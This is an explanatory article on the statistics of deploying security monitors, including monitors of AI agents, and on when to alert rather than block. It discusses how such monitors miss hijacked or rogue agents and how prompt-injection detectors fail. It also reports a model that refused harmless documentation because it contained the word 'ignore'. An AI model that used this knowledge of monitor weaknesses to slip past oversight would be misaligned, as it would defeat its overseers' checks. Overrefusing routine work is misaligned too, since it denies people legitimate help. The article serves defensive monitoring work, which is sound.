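# Alerting or blocking: how to deploy AI security monitors with high false-positive rates

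## Monitors, their errors and the responses they can trigger

An AI security monitor is a model or a set of rules that scores activity for signs of attack, misuse or other harm. Monitors can check a company's network traffic, a chatbot's conversations with users, or the actions of an AI agent. An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task on its own, running commands, opening files and sending messages. If a score is high enough, the monitor flags the activity, and the organisation that operates the monitor must decide what happens next. A flag can stop the activity at once or only notify a person, who investigates while it continues.

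All monitors make mistakes, and a monitor that looks for something rare will usually flag more harmless activity than harmful. Under a common rule of thumb, a monitor that is often wrong should only advise security staff, who then stop any harmful activity themselves. To judge whether this rule is sound, we first need to define some terms, partly because "often wrong" has two quite different meanings.

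### From event to flag

An event is whatever a monitor judges as one unit, which may be a log record, an action, a conversation or a whole account. For example, if an agent that handles office email reads a document marked confidential and then proposes to send a message to an address outside the company, the proposal is the event.

Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open standard for checks on agents, covers a case much like this one. Just before the agent uses a tool (here, the function that sends email), the software running the agent hands over the tool's name, the recipient's address and a snapshot of the context, which can include the agent's earlier steps and the sensitivity of the data it has handled. Classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, can add their findings, as can a second language model acting as a judge. A policy then returns one of four verdicts: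 allow, warn, deny or escalate. In Microsoft's example, the policy forbids external recipients, so the email is not sent. The snapshot is needed because the same action can be safe in one context and dangerous in another, and a classifier that sees only the text of a message cannot tell the difference. For example, Microsoft says an agent can safely use a credential for the chat service Slack to post a meeting summary, but the same credential becomes risky once the agent has read something confidential.

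A rule like that one gives a yes or a no. Many monitors give a score instead, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the monitor flags an event. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page from a machine learning course, gives the example of a spam filter that scores one email 0.99 and another 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter marks both as spam, but with a threshold of 0.95 it marks only the first. Some products let the operator choose from only a few preset levels. The guardrails in Microsoft's Foundry, a platform for building AI applications, grade violent, hateful, sexual and self-harm content by severity, and the operator picks the lowest grade that gets flagged.

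Google's hypothetical filter outputs a probability, but many monitors' scores are not probabilities. OpenAI's moderation tool returns a number between 0 and 1 for each category of harmful content, with higher numbers meaning more confidence. OpenAI warns against reading these numbers as probabilities, according to the Microsoft forum answer *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API*. A score of 0.9 therefore does not mean that nine in ten events with that score are harmful. To estimate the real proportion, an operator has to check a sample of those events and count the harmful ones.

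The mistakes a monitor makes depend largely on how it produces its score. *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), written for the US standards agency NIST, describes several detection methods for computer networks. Signature-based detection compares events with patterns from known threats, so a signature for a malicious attachment named "freepics.exe" misses the same file under the name "freepics2.exe". Anomaly-based detection builds a profile of normal activity over days or weeks and flags departures from it. It can catch previously unseen attacks, but it can also flag a large file transfer that the IT department runs once a month if the training period didn't include one. Analysts often struggle to work out why an anomaly alert fired. The guide is old, and according to its entry in NIST's catalogue, the agency retired a 2012 draft revision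 without finishing it. The guide's product descriptions have aged more than its basic distinctions, which apply fairly easily to monitors of AI systems.

### Four outcomes and the rates built from them

An event is either harmful or harmless, and the monitor either flags it or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. The table gives invented figures for a monitor that checked 1,000 events, 20 of them harmful.

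| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 true positives | 49 false positives | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 false negatives | 931 true negatives | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate, also called recall or the detection rate, is the share of harmful events that the monitor flags (16 of 20, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags (49 of 980, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged events that are harmful (16 of 65, or about 25%). The base rate is the share of all events that are harmful (20 of 1,000, or 2%). The likelihood ratio is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate (80% divided by 5%, or 16). It measures how far a flag should shift one's estimate of the probability that an event is harmful.

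This monitor flags 5% of harmless events, and 75% of its flags are false. Both figures describe the same 1,000 events, and they differ because so few of those events are harmful. People arguing about a monitor with "high false positives" will misunderstand each other if one side means the 5% and the other means the 75%.

Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is little help in settling it. The monitor in the table gets 94.7% of its verdicts right, but one that never flagged anything would get 98% right and catch no attacks. For this reason, Google advises against using accuracy when one class of event is rare.

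At a lower threshold, the same monitor might flag 19 of the 20 harmful events and 196 of the harmless ones. Its false-positive rate would rise from 5% to 20%, and its precision would drop to about 9%. At a higher threshold, it might flag 10 harmful events and 5 harmless ones. Two-thirds of its flags would then be correct, but it would miss half of the harmful events. Raising a threshold can only remove flags, both true and false, so the operator is always trading one error against the other. How favorable this tradeoff is depends on how well the scores separate harmful events from harmless ones.

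Young's *Intrusion Detection*, a set of University of Texas lecture slides, points out that it is easy to avoid one type of error if you ignore the other. A monitor can flag everything and miss no attacks, or flag nothing and raise no false alarms. Scarfone and Mell report that many organisations accept more false positives in order to miss fewer attacks, which means analysts spend more time separating false alarms from real attacks. An operator who sets a threshold this way is assuming that something will sort the flags before they do any damage. If the operator later connects the same flags to an automatic block, that assumption no longer holds, and the threshold needs to be reconsidered.

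### What a flag can set off

The mildest response is to record the flag and do nothing else. In Microsoft Foundry's annotate mode, the system reports a detection but lets the content through, while filter mode also blocks it. In mid-2026, Microsoft offered annotate mode for models but not for agents, whose guardrails were still in preview and could only "annotate and block".

Before a monitor goes fully live, it can run in shadow mode, where it processes real traffic and records what it would have done without doing it. Scarfone and Mell describe sensors with a simulation mode of this kind. They advise organisations to start with only a few sensors and with prevention switched off, because a new deployment tends to produce a large number of false positives until someone has tuned it. In their account, a noisy monitor should not block at first but may do so once it has improved, which is a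 weaker rule than one under which noisy monitors should never block.

An alert is a flag sent to a person by email, pager or console message while the activity continues. It usually contains only basic information, so the recipient has to look up the rest.

A hold stops the activity until a person or a system checks it. If the flag is false, the activity resumes and the damage is a delay. For example, an agent is on hold while it waits for its user's permission to run a command. The "escalate" verdict in Microsoft's specification is the closest to this response.

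A block stops the activity before any person has looked at it. According to Scarfone and Mell, a network monitor can end the connection, bar the account or address behind it, or cut off all access to the machine under attack. If a false positive triggers that last response, everyone loses the service, which may be what an attacker would have wanted. Some systems block more narrowly, stripping an infected attachment from an email and delivering the rest.

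The effect of a false positive depends on how forceful the response is. A record uses storage, an alert takes a reviewer's time, and a hold or block delays or stops someone who was doing something harmless. More forceful responses are more useful for true positives, because recording an attack does nothing to stop it and an alert stops it only if someone acts in time.

Administrators can usually switch prevention on or off for each type of alert, rather than choosing one response for the whole monitor (Radack, 2007, *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems*, a NIST bulletin). They can also combine responses. Scarfone and Mell observe that staff may want an alert even about an attack the system has blocked, because the attacker may try the same weakness again by a route the monitor does not recognise.

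### Before the event takes effect, or after

Network security has names for two ways of using a monitor. An intrusion detection system watches for possible attacks, logs them and reports them. An intrusion prevention system does the same and can also try to stop them. The two are often the same product. Scarfone and Mell note that administrators can usually turn off the prevention features of a prevention system, which makes it work as a detection system.

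An inline sensor sits in the path of the traffic, so it can block a packet before it goes any further. A passive sensor receives a copy of the traffic, and the original is already on its way by the time the sensor has analysed the copy. Some passive sensors can inject packets to disrupt a connection, but this is less effective than inline blocking. Scarfone and Mell therefore recommend inline sensors where the organisation intends to use prevention and passive sensors where it does not. Young similarly describes detection systems as reactive by nature, because the attack has already begun when they act.

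Monitors of AI systems divide the same way. A monitor that checks an agent's tool call before the tool runs can stop the agent from sending an email, while one that checks the log that evening can only detect that the email was sent. The later check is still useful because it can lead the operator to shut the account or fix the weakness, but by then it can stop only later actions.

Checking events before they proceed delays harmless ones as much as harmful ones. Microsoft estimates that each check in Foundry adds roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds. Someone also has to decide what happens when a check breaks down. Microsoft's specification for agents fails closed, so an action does not go ahead if the check cannot finish. An inline monitor also covers only the points where it is placed. If a Foundry agent has a control for violent content on its inputs and outputs but not on its tool calls, those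 calls are not scanned for it, whatever the threshold.

### Three jobs for a person

"Keeping a human involved" can mean at least three jobs, which differ in how many events the person sees and what happens while they decide.

In the first job, a person approves each action beforehand. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally worked this way by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it requested approval before every file write and every command. Each action waits until the user answers, and because no monitor filters the actions first, nearly all the requests are harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

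Anthropic has since tested this by giving 1,053 paid professional testers a session with the agent and, partway through, replacing one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The automatic check would have stopped 89% of such commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic sells the product and had an interest in this result, and paid testers may have less to lose than developers working on their own machines, but the gap is very large. Both figures are true-positive rates, and the choice between human approval and the automatic check also depends on how often each stops a harmless command.

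The second job is to investigate alerts. Large organisations give it to analysts in a security operations centre, the team that watches their systems. The analysts see only what a monitor has flagged, a much smaller and more suspicious stream than the user of an unfiltered agent sees. The flagged activity continues while they investigate. People who say that a monitor should "only advise" usually mean this job.

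In the third job, the system acts by itself while a person watches and steps in when something looks wrong. Experienced users of Claude Code tend to move into this role. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a report on a study by Anthropic, describes users who stop approving each step and, in the longest sessions, let the agent run for more than forty minutes at a stretch, but interrupt it more often than beginners do. Anthropic also allows arrangements in between, where users mark some kinds of action as always allowed, some as needing approval and others as blocked, or approve a whole plan before the agent starts.

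People in any of these jobs may not do the work as described. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), defines oversight as active involvement by at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and is able to intervene. If that person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the EDPS argues, the decision is in effect automatic. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the tool. Where people rely on a system this heavily, the EDPS wants its operator to presume that it is running on its own. If reviewers treat a monitor's alerts the same way, the alerts work as slow blocks, and the monitor's false positives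 are blocked too.

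## Why most alerts about rare events are false

In most security work, attacks make up far less than the 2% of events in the invented example above, and precision falls roughly in proportion to the base rate.

### Bayes' rule for alerts

A monitor's flags come from two pools. Harmful events contribute true positives, in proportion to the base rate multiplied by the true-positive rate. Harmless events contribute false positives, in proportion to the remaining share of events multiplied by the false-positive rate. Precision is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two:

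precision = (base rate × true-positive rate) / (base rate × true-positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, and it is easier to use with odds. In the earlier example, the odds that an event is harmful are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49, before any flag. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio of 16, which gives 16 to 49, or a precision of about 25%. If only 1 event in 10,000 were harmful, a flag from the same monitor would bring the odds to 16 to 9,999, or a precision of about 0.16%.

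Axelsson applied the rule to computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) and expanded the argument a year later in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He starts with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people produce about 100 false positives for every true one. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring the base rate when judging such a result.

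### Two intrusions in a million records

Axelsson describes a hypothetical network with a few tens of workstations, a couple of dozen users and one security officer. It logs a million audit records a day. He assumes at most two attempted intrusions a day. Each leaves traces in about ten records, an estimate he took from an earlier study of real system logs. Two intrusions would therefore leave traces in about 20 of the day's million records, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

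Suppose the monitor catches every hostile record. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, it produces 20 true flags and about 10 false ones each day, so its precision is about 67%. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it produces the same 20 true flags and about 1,000 false ones, so its precision is about 2%.

The true-positive rate affects precision much less than the false-positive rate does. If the better monitor caught 70% of hostile records instead of all of them, its precision would only fall to 58%. If it still caught all of them but its false-positive rate rose tenfold, to 1 in 10,000, precision would fall to 17%. For half of its flags to be right, a monitor on this network needs a true-positive rate about 50,000 times its false-positive rate. When Axelsson compared published test results with this standard, a few detectors came close, but several had false-positive rates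 between 10 and 1,000 times too high.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on what he chose to count and on how often he supposed attackers would try.

### What counts as one event

Axelsson treats each group of ten records as one event, so his network has 100,000 events a day, two of them hostile. This grouping doesn't change the base rate or the precision, but a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 now produces one false alarm a day instead of the ten it would produce if applied to each record. He concedes that he "somewhat skirted the issue" of how much data a monitor should analyze at once.

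The choice matters more when the unit is a person's account. Suppose that the network has 24 users who produce equal numbers of records, that the two intrusions use different accounts, and that the monitor catches every hostile record and flags 1 in 100,000 harmless ones at random. The operator can count its flags in several ways:

| What the operator flags | Base rate | False-positive rate | True flags a day | False flags a day | Precision |
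|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each suspicious record | 0.002% | 0.001% | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| Accounts with at least one flagged record | 8.3% | 34% | 2 | 7.5 | 21% |
| Accounts with at least three flagged records | 8.3% | 0.9% | 2 | 0.2 | 91% |

Every row uses the same monitor, whose specification correctly lists a false-positive rate of 0.001%. Each account produces about 42,000 records a day, so a harmless user has a 34% chance of at least one false flag each day. An operator who automatically suspended every flagged account would lock out seven or eight innocent users a day to stop two intruders.

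Some monitors of AI agents use an any-flag rule of this kind. Meta's AlignmentCheck has a language model judge each action an agent takes, and flags the whole session if the model flags any action. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) ran it with an open model, and it flagged 17% of harmless sessions on one benchmark. All else being equal, longer harmless sessions are more likely to be flagged under this rule, so a false-positive rate measured on short test tasks probably understates the rate for an agent that works for hours.

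### Adding up weak signals

The last row of the table shows how an operator can get good precision from a monitor whose individual flags are unreliable. An intruder's ten records all belong to one account, while random false flags are spread across all accounts. Requiring three flags on the same account therefore removes nearly all of the false positives and loses few detections. Even if the monitor caught only 70% of hostile records, it would flag at least three of the ten in 99.8% of intrusions, provided its misses were independent.

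*Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) applies a more refined version of this idea to port scans, in which an attacker tries many addresses in search of a vulnerable machine. One failed connection proves very little. But *Real-time detection of malicious network activity using stochastic models*, a thesis on the method, explains that scanners fail more often than harmless visitors, who usually try addresses that exist. The detector updates the odds of a scan after each connection from the same remote machine and stops once the evidence is strong enough either way. If, for illustration, scanners fail 80% of the time and harmless visitors 20%, each failure has a likelihood ratio of 4. Eight failures in a row multiply the odds by about 65,000, enough to make a scan more likely than not even at Axelsson's base rate.

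Multiplying the ratios like this assumes that each failure is independent evidence, but one harmless habit often sets off a monitor repeatedly. If a single user's backup script caused all ten daily false flags in the table, both account rules would flag that user and the two intruders every day, for a precision of 67%. That is higher than the table suggests for the any-flag rule and lower for the three-flag rule.

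Apple's 2021 plan to detect known child abuse images in iCloud photo libraries raised the same problem on a much larger scale. Apple planned to have people review an account only after it had 30 matches, and promised a false-positive rate of one in a trillion per account, according to ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism*. If the algorithm falsely matched one photo in a million at random, a library of 100,000 photos would have about a 10% chance of containing one false match and effectively no chance of containing 30. But Open Privacy objected that the algorithm might not treat all kinds of image alike, and that outsiders knew almost nothing about the photos Apple had tested it on. Someone with many photos of a kind the algorithm handles badly could get many false matches, so Apple's safety margin had to cover that person as well as the average customer.

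### The alerts at one security operations centre

Axelsson had to guess how often attackers would try. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, had records. They analysed 115.6 million alerts that a network monitoring tool produced between 2018 and 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research computing centre in Illinois. The daily average was about 134,000 alerts in the first part of that period and about 24,000 in the second, from December 2020 to July 2022, when the centre had better-tuned rules. For the second part, the researchers sorted the alerts by cause:

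| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempts | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign triggers (correct matches on legitimate activity) | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

About 1 alert in 13,000 came from a successful attack. Only three attacks caused these 1,114 alerts, and one attack caused 1,101 of them. In that attack, in November 2021, an intruder entered a database server through a username that had no password, then used the server to scan and attack other machines. The first alert came two minutes after the intruder connected, and an analyst cut the server off about three and a half hours later. The attack accounted for 6% of all alerts that day. Without it, only about one alert in a million over the whole period would have come from a successful attack.

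These data come from one monitoring tool at one centre with an unusually open network. The 0.01% could also be too low, since some of the unknown alerts may come from attacks that nobody noticed. Despite the many alerts, the tool raised no relevant ones for four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. Users or other parties discovered those four.

The precision figures in the table also depend on the definition of harm. Yang and colleagues count an alert as true only if the attack succeeds, which gives a precision of 0.01%. Axelsson counted attempts, and by his definition at least 27% of the same alerts were true. The right definition depends on the response. An analyst gains little from reading about a scan that has already failed, but it is still worth blocking the scan automatically. The lower figure is therefore the relevant one when people review the alerts, and the higher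 one when the alerts trigger automatic blocks.

### When attacks become common

Failed attempts at the centre caused about 6,800 alerts a day, whereas Axelsson's example assumes one or two attempted intrusions a day. The figures are not strictly comparable, because one attacker can set off many alerts and most of these alerts came from simple address scans. Still, his assumption looks far too low for a network open to the internet today.

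A rise in attacks can raise the share of flags that are true. By Axelsson's formula, with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 and perfect detection, half of all flags are true once 1 event in 1,000 is hostile. That is far below the level Axelsson had in mind when he doubted that more attacks would help. He suggested that intrusive activity might have to reach 30% or more, by which time the network would be in serious trouble anyway. On his network, 1 hostile event in 1,000 means 100 intrusions a day, which one automated campaign could easily produce. So it can make sense to alert on a flag in a quiet week and block on the same flag during an attack.

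It is hard to know when the base rate has risen, because harmless alerts surge too. The Illinois centre's alerts peaked in early 2022, soon after a serious flaw was disclosed in Log4j, a widely used logging program. Outside security firms working with the centre caused about 2.5 million of the alerts from that period by testing its systems for the flaw.

### Correct matches on legitimate activity

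Those tests are an example of benign triggers, which Yang and colleagues distinguish from plain errors. In a plain error, the monitor flags something that isn't there, perhaps because of a faulty rule. With a benign trigger, the monitor detects what it was built to detect, but the organisation has a legitimate reason for the activity. For example, a rule against weak encryption keys may fire on an old machine that is about to be retired. At the Illinois centre, another 1.4 million alerts concerned outside web domains hosted on the centre's own addresses. Such domains can indicate a hijacked machine, but these belonged to joint projects with other institutions. The benign-trigger category is somewhat loose, since more than a third of it consists of notices that logging had failed, which are unrelated to attacks. *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, also attributes most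 apparent false alarms to benign triggers, based on interviews with analysts.

A better detector can eliminate plain errors but often not benign triggers, because a hired tester's scan may look exactly like a criminal's. To tell them apart, the monitor needs context from outside the event, such as a list of the testers' addresses. Yang and colleagues worked with two of the centre's analysts to compile this information, and found that much of it had never been written down. The most persistent "attacker" in their data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the automatic blocking.

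Even cautious blocking catches benign triggers. The centre blocked automatically only on patterns in which it had high confidence, and this handled 45% of alerts in the second period. By the researchers' own counts, 39% of those alerts were benign triggers. The policy may still have been sensible, because an outside tester who temporarily loses access is unlikely to suffer much. The same error rate would be much harder to accept if each block had stopped a scientist's work.

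The usual remedy for false alerts is to add an exception to the rule. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) studied nine years of changes to a large public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 87% of exceptions were still in force three years later. Each exception removes false positives but can also let an attack through. Among exceptions based on a program's location or name, 64% could be exploited by an attacker who had no special access and simply chose the right filename. An operator who adds exceptions to raise precision should therefore remeasure the true-positive rate.

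### Benchmarks with too many attacks

Developers usually test monitors on datasets in which attacks are common, because a realistic sample would contain too few attacks to measure detection. Abbasi and colleagues looked at eleven evaluations of monitors that read records of AI agents' tool calls. In the test sets that mixed harmful and harmless cases, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the cases, and no evaluation varied that share.

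They then trained several detectors. One had an AUROC of 0.879, which means that a randomly chosen hijacked session gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one 88% of the time. AUROC does not depend on the base rate. At the chosen threshold, the detector caught 77% of hijacked sessions and flagged 19% of harmless ones. Half the sessions in the test set were attacks, so about 80% of its flags were correct. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, 7.6% of its flags would be correct, and if 0.1% were hijacked, 0.4% would be.

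Readers can use published true-positive and false-positive rates to redo this calculation for any base rate, but the result will often be wrong because the rates don't carry over to real use. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. Depending on the mix, its precision at a 2% attack rate ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. A benchmark with few hard negatives will therefore make a monitor look better than it is. When the researchers hid the names of all the tools the agents used, as if the tools were new to the detector, its false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66%.

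Some benchmarks use base rates well above 1%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests language models as monitors, uses an estimate that about 8% of real user queries to language models are malicious, though it calls this only a rough proxy for how often a model itself misbehaves. *StepShield* (2026) uses a similar rate, 8.1%, to calculate precision for monitors of rogue agents. Its best monitor, a language model, catches 95% of rogue behaviour and flags 5.6% of harmless behaviour, which gives a precision of about 60%. If only 1 case in 1,000 were rogue, the same monitor's precision would be under 2%.

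An operator can sometimes raise the base rate by choosing when to run the monitor. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against AI-generated impersonation, recommends checking only at high-value moments, such as just before a large bank transfer. Fraudsters have to reach that point and most harmless calls never do, so fraud makes up a larger share of the calls the monitor checks.

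### Low rates at a large service

Suppose a chatbot service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are seriously harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of these and flags only 0.1% of harmless conversations produces 90 true flags and about 10,000 false ones every day. Its precision is below 1%, even though its likelihood ratio of 900 is far better than that of any monitor in the *StepShield* figures above.

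False flags also accumulate for individual users. Someone who has three harmless conversations a day has nearly 1,100 in a year. If false flags fell at random, about two-thirds of such users would get at least one within the year, and closing every flagged account would eventually remove most of the service's regular customers. In practice, the flags would probably cluster on people whose ordinary work resembles misuse, such as security researchers, so fewer users would be flagged, but each would be flagged repeatedly.

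It is also hard to confirm in advance that a false-positive rate is low enough. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged none of 825 harmless sessions, but that result only shows that its true false-positive rate is probably below about 0.4%. On 10 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.4% would mean 40,000 false flags.

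## When an alert carries no information

In the examples so far, a flag always raised the probability that an event was harmful, even where most flags were false. Some monitors, however, flag harmful and harmless events at the same rate. Their likelihood ratio is 1, so a flag does not change the odds of an attack. Their alerts are worth no more than a random sample of events, but the common rule would still use these monitors for alerts only, because they are wrong too often to block.

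### A monitor that learned mainly from attacks

In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2025) describes training a language model to find attacks in traces. A trace is a time-stamped record of the tools that one or more AI agents used during a task. Reading the whole trace makes sense because each step of an attack can look harmless alone. For example, one agent queries a database, a second compresses the results and a third uploads them to an outside server.

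Del Rosario fine-tuned (further trained) Foundation-Sec, a model specialised in cybersecurity, on 80,851 examples. Of these, 45,825 came from 18 public datasets. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the other 35,026, which were synthetic traces of coordinated attacks, gradual attempts to gain more access, and breaches of privacy rules.

He estimates that 90% of the data focused on attacks. His breakdown doesn't support this figure for the whole dataset, since about 19,000 examples, nearly a quarter, come from collections about helpful or factually accurate answers. But those examples can't teach a model what an ordinary backup or sales report looks like in a trace. Every type of synthetic trace he lists is an attack or a violation, and he acknowledges that harmless workflows were "underrepresented", so attacks and violations may have made up more than 90% of the traces.

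The fine-tuned model did well on a 70-question multiple-choice test of security knowledge, where it got 74% right, against 43% for the original model. Del Rosario then tested it on 30 traces, half malicious and half benign, and asked it to call each one benign, suspicious or malicious:

| Model's verdict | 15 malicious traces | 15 benign traces |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 9 | 10 |
| Suspicious | 6 | 5 |
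| Benign | 0 | 0 |

If only "malicious" counts as a flag, the true-positive rate is 60% and the false-positive rate is 66.7%.

Del Rosario tried to fix this by rewriting the prompt. The new version stated that most business workflows are harmless, listed signs of harmless and malicious activity, and gave two worked examples. In one, an agent queries a database, produces a PDF and emails it to a manager, and the correct verdict is "benign". One of the test traces had the same sequence of steps, and under the original prompt the model had classified it as "data exfiltration" (stealing data by sending it outside). The new prompt changed none of the summary figures. The model still cleared none of the harmless traces, not even the one that matched the worked example.

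Del Rosario concludes from this that prompts cannot correct a bias that comes from training. One prompt and 30 traces are too little evidence for that, though they do show that telling this model about the base rate didn't help. He recommends the model for "monitoring and alerting only, not automated blocking".

### What an analyst would gain from the alerts

Del Rosario is right to advise against automatic blocking, which would stop two-thirds of harmless work, but that doesn't make the alerts useful. The monitor flagged 60% of malicious traces and 66.7% of harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.9, so a "malicious" verdict slightly lowers the odds of an attack. Half of the traces in the test were malicious, but only 47.4% of the flagged ones were. If 1% of traces were malicious, about 0.9% of the flagged ones would be.

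Suppose a company's agents produce 10,000 traces, 100 of them malicious, and the monitor's error rates stay the same. Analysts would receive 6,660 alerts, 60 of them for attacks. If they instead picked 6,660 traces at random, they would expect to find about 67 attacks.

The model labeled 6 of the 15 malicious traces and 5 of the 15 benign ones "suspicious", a likelihood ratio of 1.2. This gives little support to Del Rosario's view that the model's use of the label shows "nuanced judgment". On these figures, "suspicious" is slightly stronger evidence of an attack than "malicious". If an operator sent analysts everything with either label, all 30 traces would become alerts, and precision would equal the base rate.

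All these figures are very rough because each group had only 15 traces. A 95% confidence interval for the likelihood ratio of a "malicious" verdict runs from about 0.5 to 1.6, so the monitor could be mildly informative or mildly misleading. An operator could reverse the verdicts of a reliably misleading monitor, but the test gives no good reason to do so here. Even if the ratio were 1.6, precision at a 1% base rate would be below 2%.

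The monitor may also work better for some attacks than for others. It correctly identified coordinated data theft by several agents and the theft of passwords and other credentials. But when an agent read a system's password file and contacted an attacker's website, the monitor labelled the trace only "suspicious". A monitor that is useless overall can still be useful for one kind of event, but finding that kind would take far more than 30 traces.

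Besides live alerts, Del Rosario suggests running the model offline on old logs and letting several versions vote. This would give analysts more time, but the versions share most of their training data and probably many of their mistakes. Del Rosario also suggests using simple rules to select risky operations, such as connections to outside networks, and having the model check only those. If 10% of the selected operations were attacks and the model's error rates stayed the same, about 9% of its "malicious" verdicts would be correct. The improvement would come entirely from the rules, and analysts would do slightly better reviewing the selected operations without the model.

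### What retraining could achieve

His main remedy is to retrain the model on 80,000 harmless and 80,000 malicious traces. He hopes for a false-positive rate of 30–50% and a true-positive rate of 75–85%, which he says would make the model fit for production use. The likelihood ratio would then be 1.5 to 2.8, and precision at a 1% base rate would be 1.5% to 2.8%. Elsewhere in the paper he sets a more ambitious target of at least 95% detection and a false-positive rate under 35%, but precision at those limits would still be only 2.7%.

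Alerts from a monitor that met these targets would carry some information. In the best case for his first target, analysts would receive 3,055 alerts from the 10,000 traces, and 85 of them would be attacks. A random sample of 3,055 traces would contain about 31. That difference might justify using the monitor as a first filter before a second check that takes few resources, but it would be a poor reason to send all 3,055 alerts to people.

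Training on more harmless examples should reduce false alarms. According to *Inference-Layer Security* (2026), a model whose training gives too little weight to harmless traffic never learns where harmless behaviour ends, so it flags anything unusual. An equal mix of safe and unsafe examples may not be best, though. In *TWGuard* (2026), a content filter for Taiwanese users flagged 0.2% of safe text when trained on 7% unsafe examples and 0.9% when trained on 50%. This is weak evidence, because the test contained only about 530 safe items, so the difference is roughly one error against five. The version trained on 7% unsafe examples also had seven times as much training data.

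### Harmless work that resembles an attack

The ten harmless traces that Del Rosario's model labelled malicious came from routine office and engineering work. The model described a check of disk space as a "resource exhaustion attempt". It reported "privilege escalation", an attempt to gain extra access rights, in an ordinary sequence of building software, testing it and copying it to a trial server. Del Rosario thinks the model had learned to treat any multi-step sequence as a threat. These are plain errors, unlike the benign triggers at the Illinois computing centre.

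Detectors of prompt injection tend to make narrower mistakes. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that an AI model will read, such as an email. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, examined a sample of their detector's false positives and sorted them by type:

| Harmless text that the detector flagged | Share of sampled false positives |
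|---|---|
| Technical instructions | 30% |
| Discussion of security or computer platforms | 26% |
| Words with several meanings, one of them suspicious | 20% |
| Creative writing or role play | 16% |

In most of these cases, the detector confused text about instructions or security with an actual attack. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes a model trained to resist injections that refused to process documentation on how "to ignore whitespace differences" between files because it contained the word "ignore". *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) reports that monitors also misread refusals and flag them, mistaking good behaviour for bad.

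The email study also supports the view that unbalanced training data cause false positives. One of the training sources for an early version of the detector holds 175,000 attacks and only 1,200 harmless texts. That version flagged 65.2% of the prompts in NotInject, a collection of harmless text with attack-like wording. After Hashmi and colleagues added some NotInject prompts to the training data, the detector flagged only 0.6% of the remaining ones. Raising the threshold was much less effective. When they raised it enough to bring false positives down to about 5%, a detector caught only 37% of the attacks in one benchmark. GPT-4.1 mini, a general-purpose model with no special training for the task, flagged 1.5% of the NotInject prompts.

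The drop to 0.6% probably overstates the improvement an operator could expect, because the added examples and the test examples came from the same collection. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested a similar remedy. It nearly eliminated false positives on harmless prompts they had written for the study, but the false-positive rate stayed well above 10% on security-related prompts from public collections. Before this extra training, their best detector flagged 1.2% of harmless text in the standard test but 31% of those public prompts. Most of its false flags had scores above 0.9, so a threshold high enough to remove them would also have missed many attacks.

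Sometimes the record itself contains too little information. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared monitors that saw only basic data about each tool call, such as the tool's name and the length of its response, with monitors that also saw what the agent sent and received. On tasks absent from training, the monitors with only basic data reached an AUROC of about 0.64, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. The best monitor that also saw the content reached 0.975. The sample traces in Del Rosario's paper list little more than actions, a few parameters and whether each step succeeded. With records like these, even a better-trained monitor may not be able to tell a sales report from data theft.

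### When review can help

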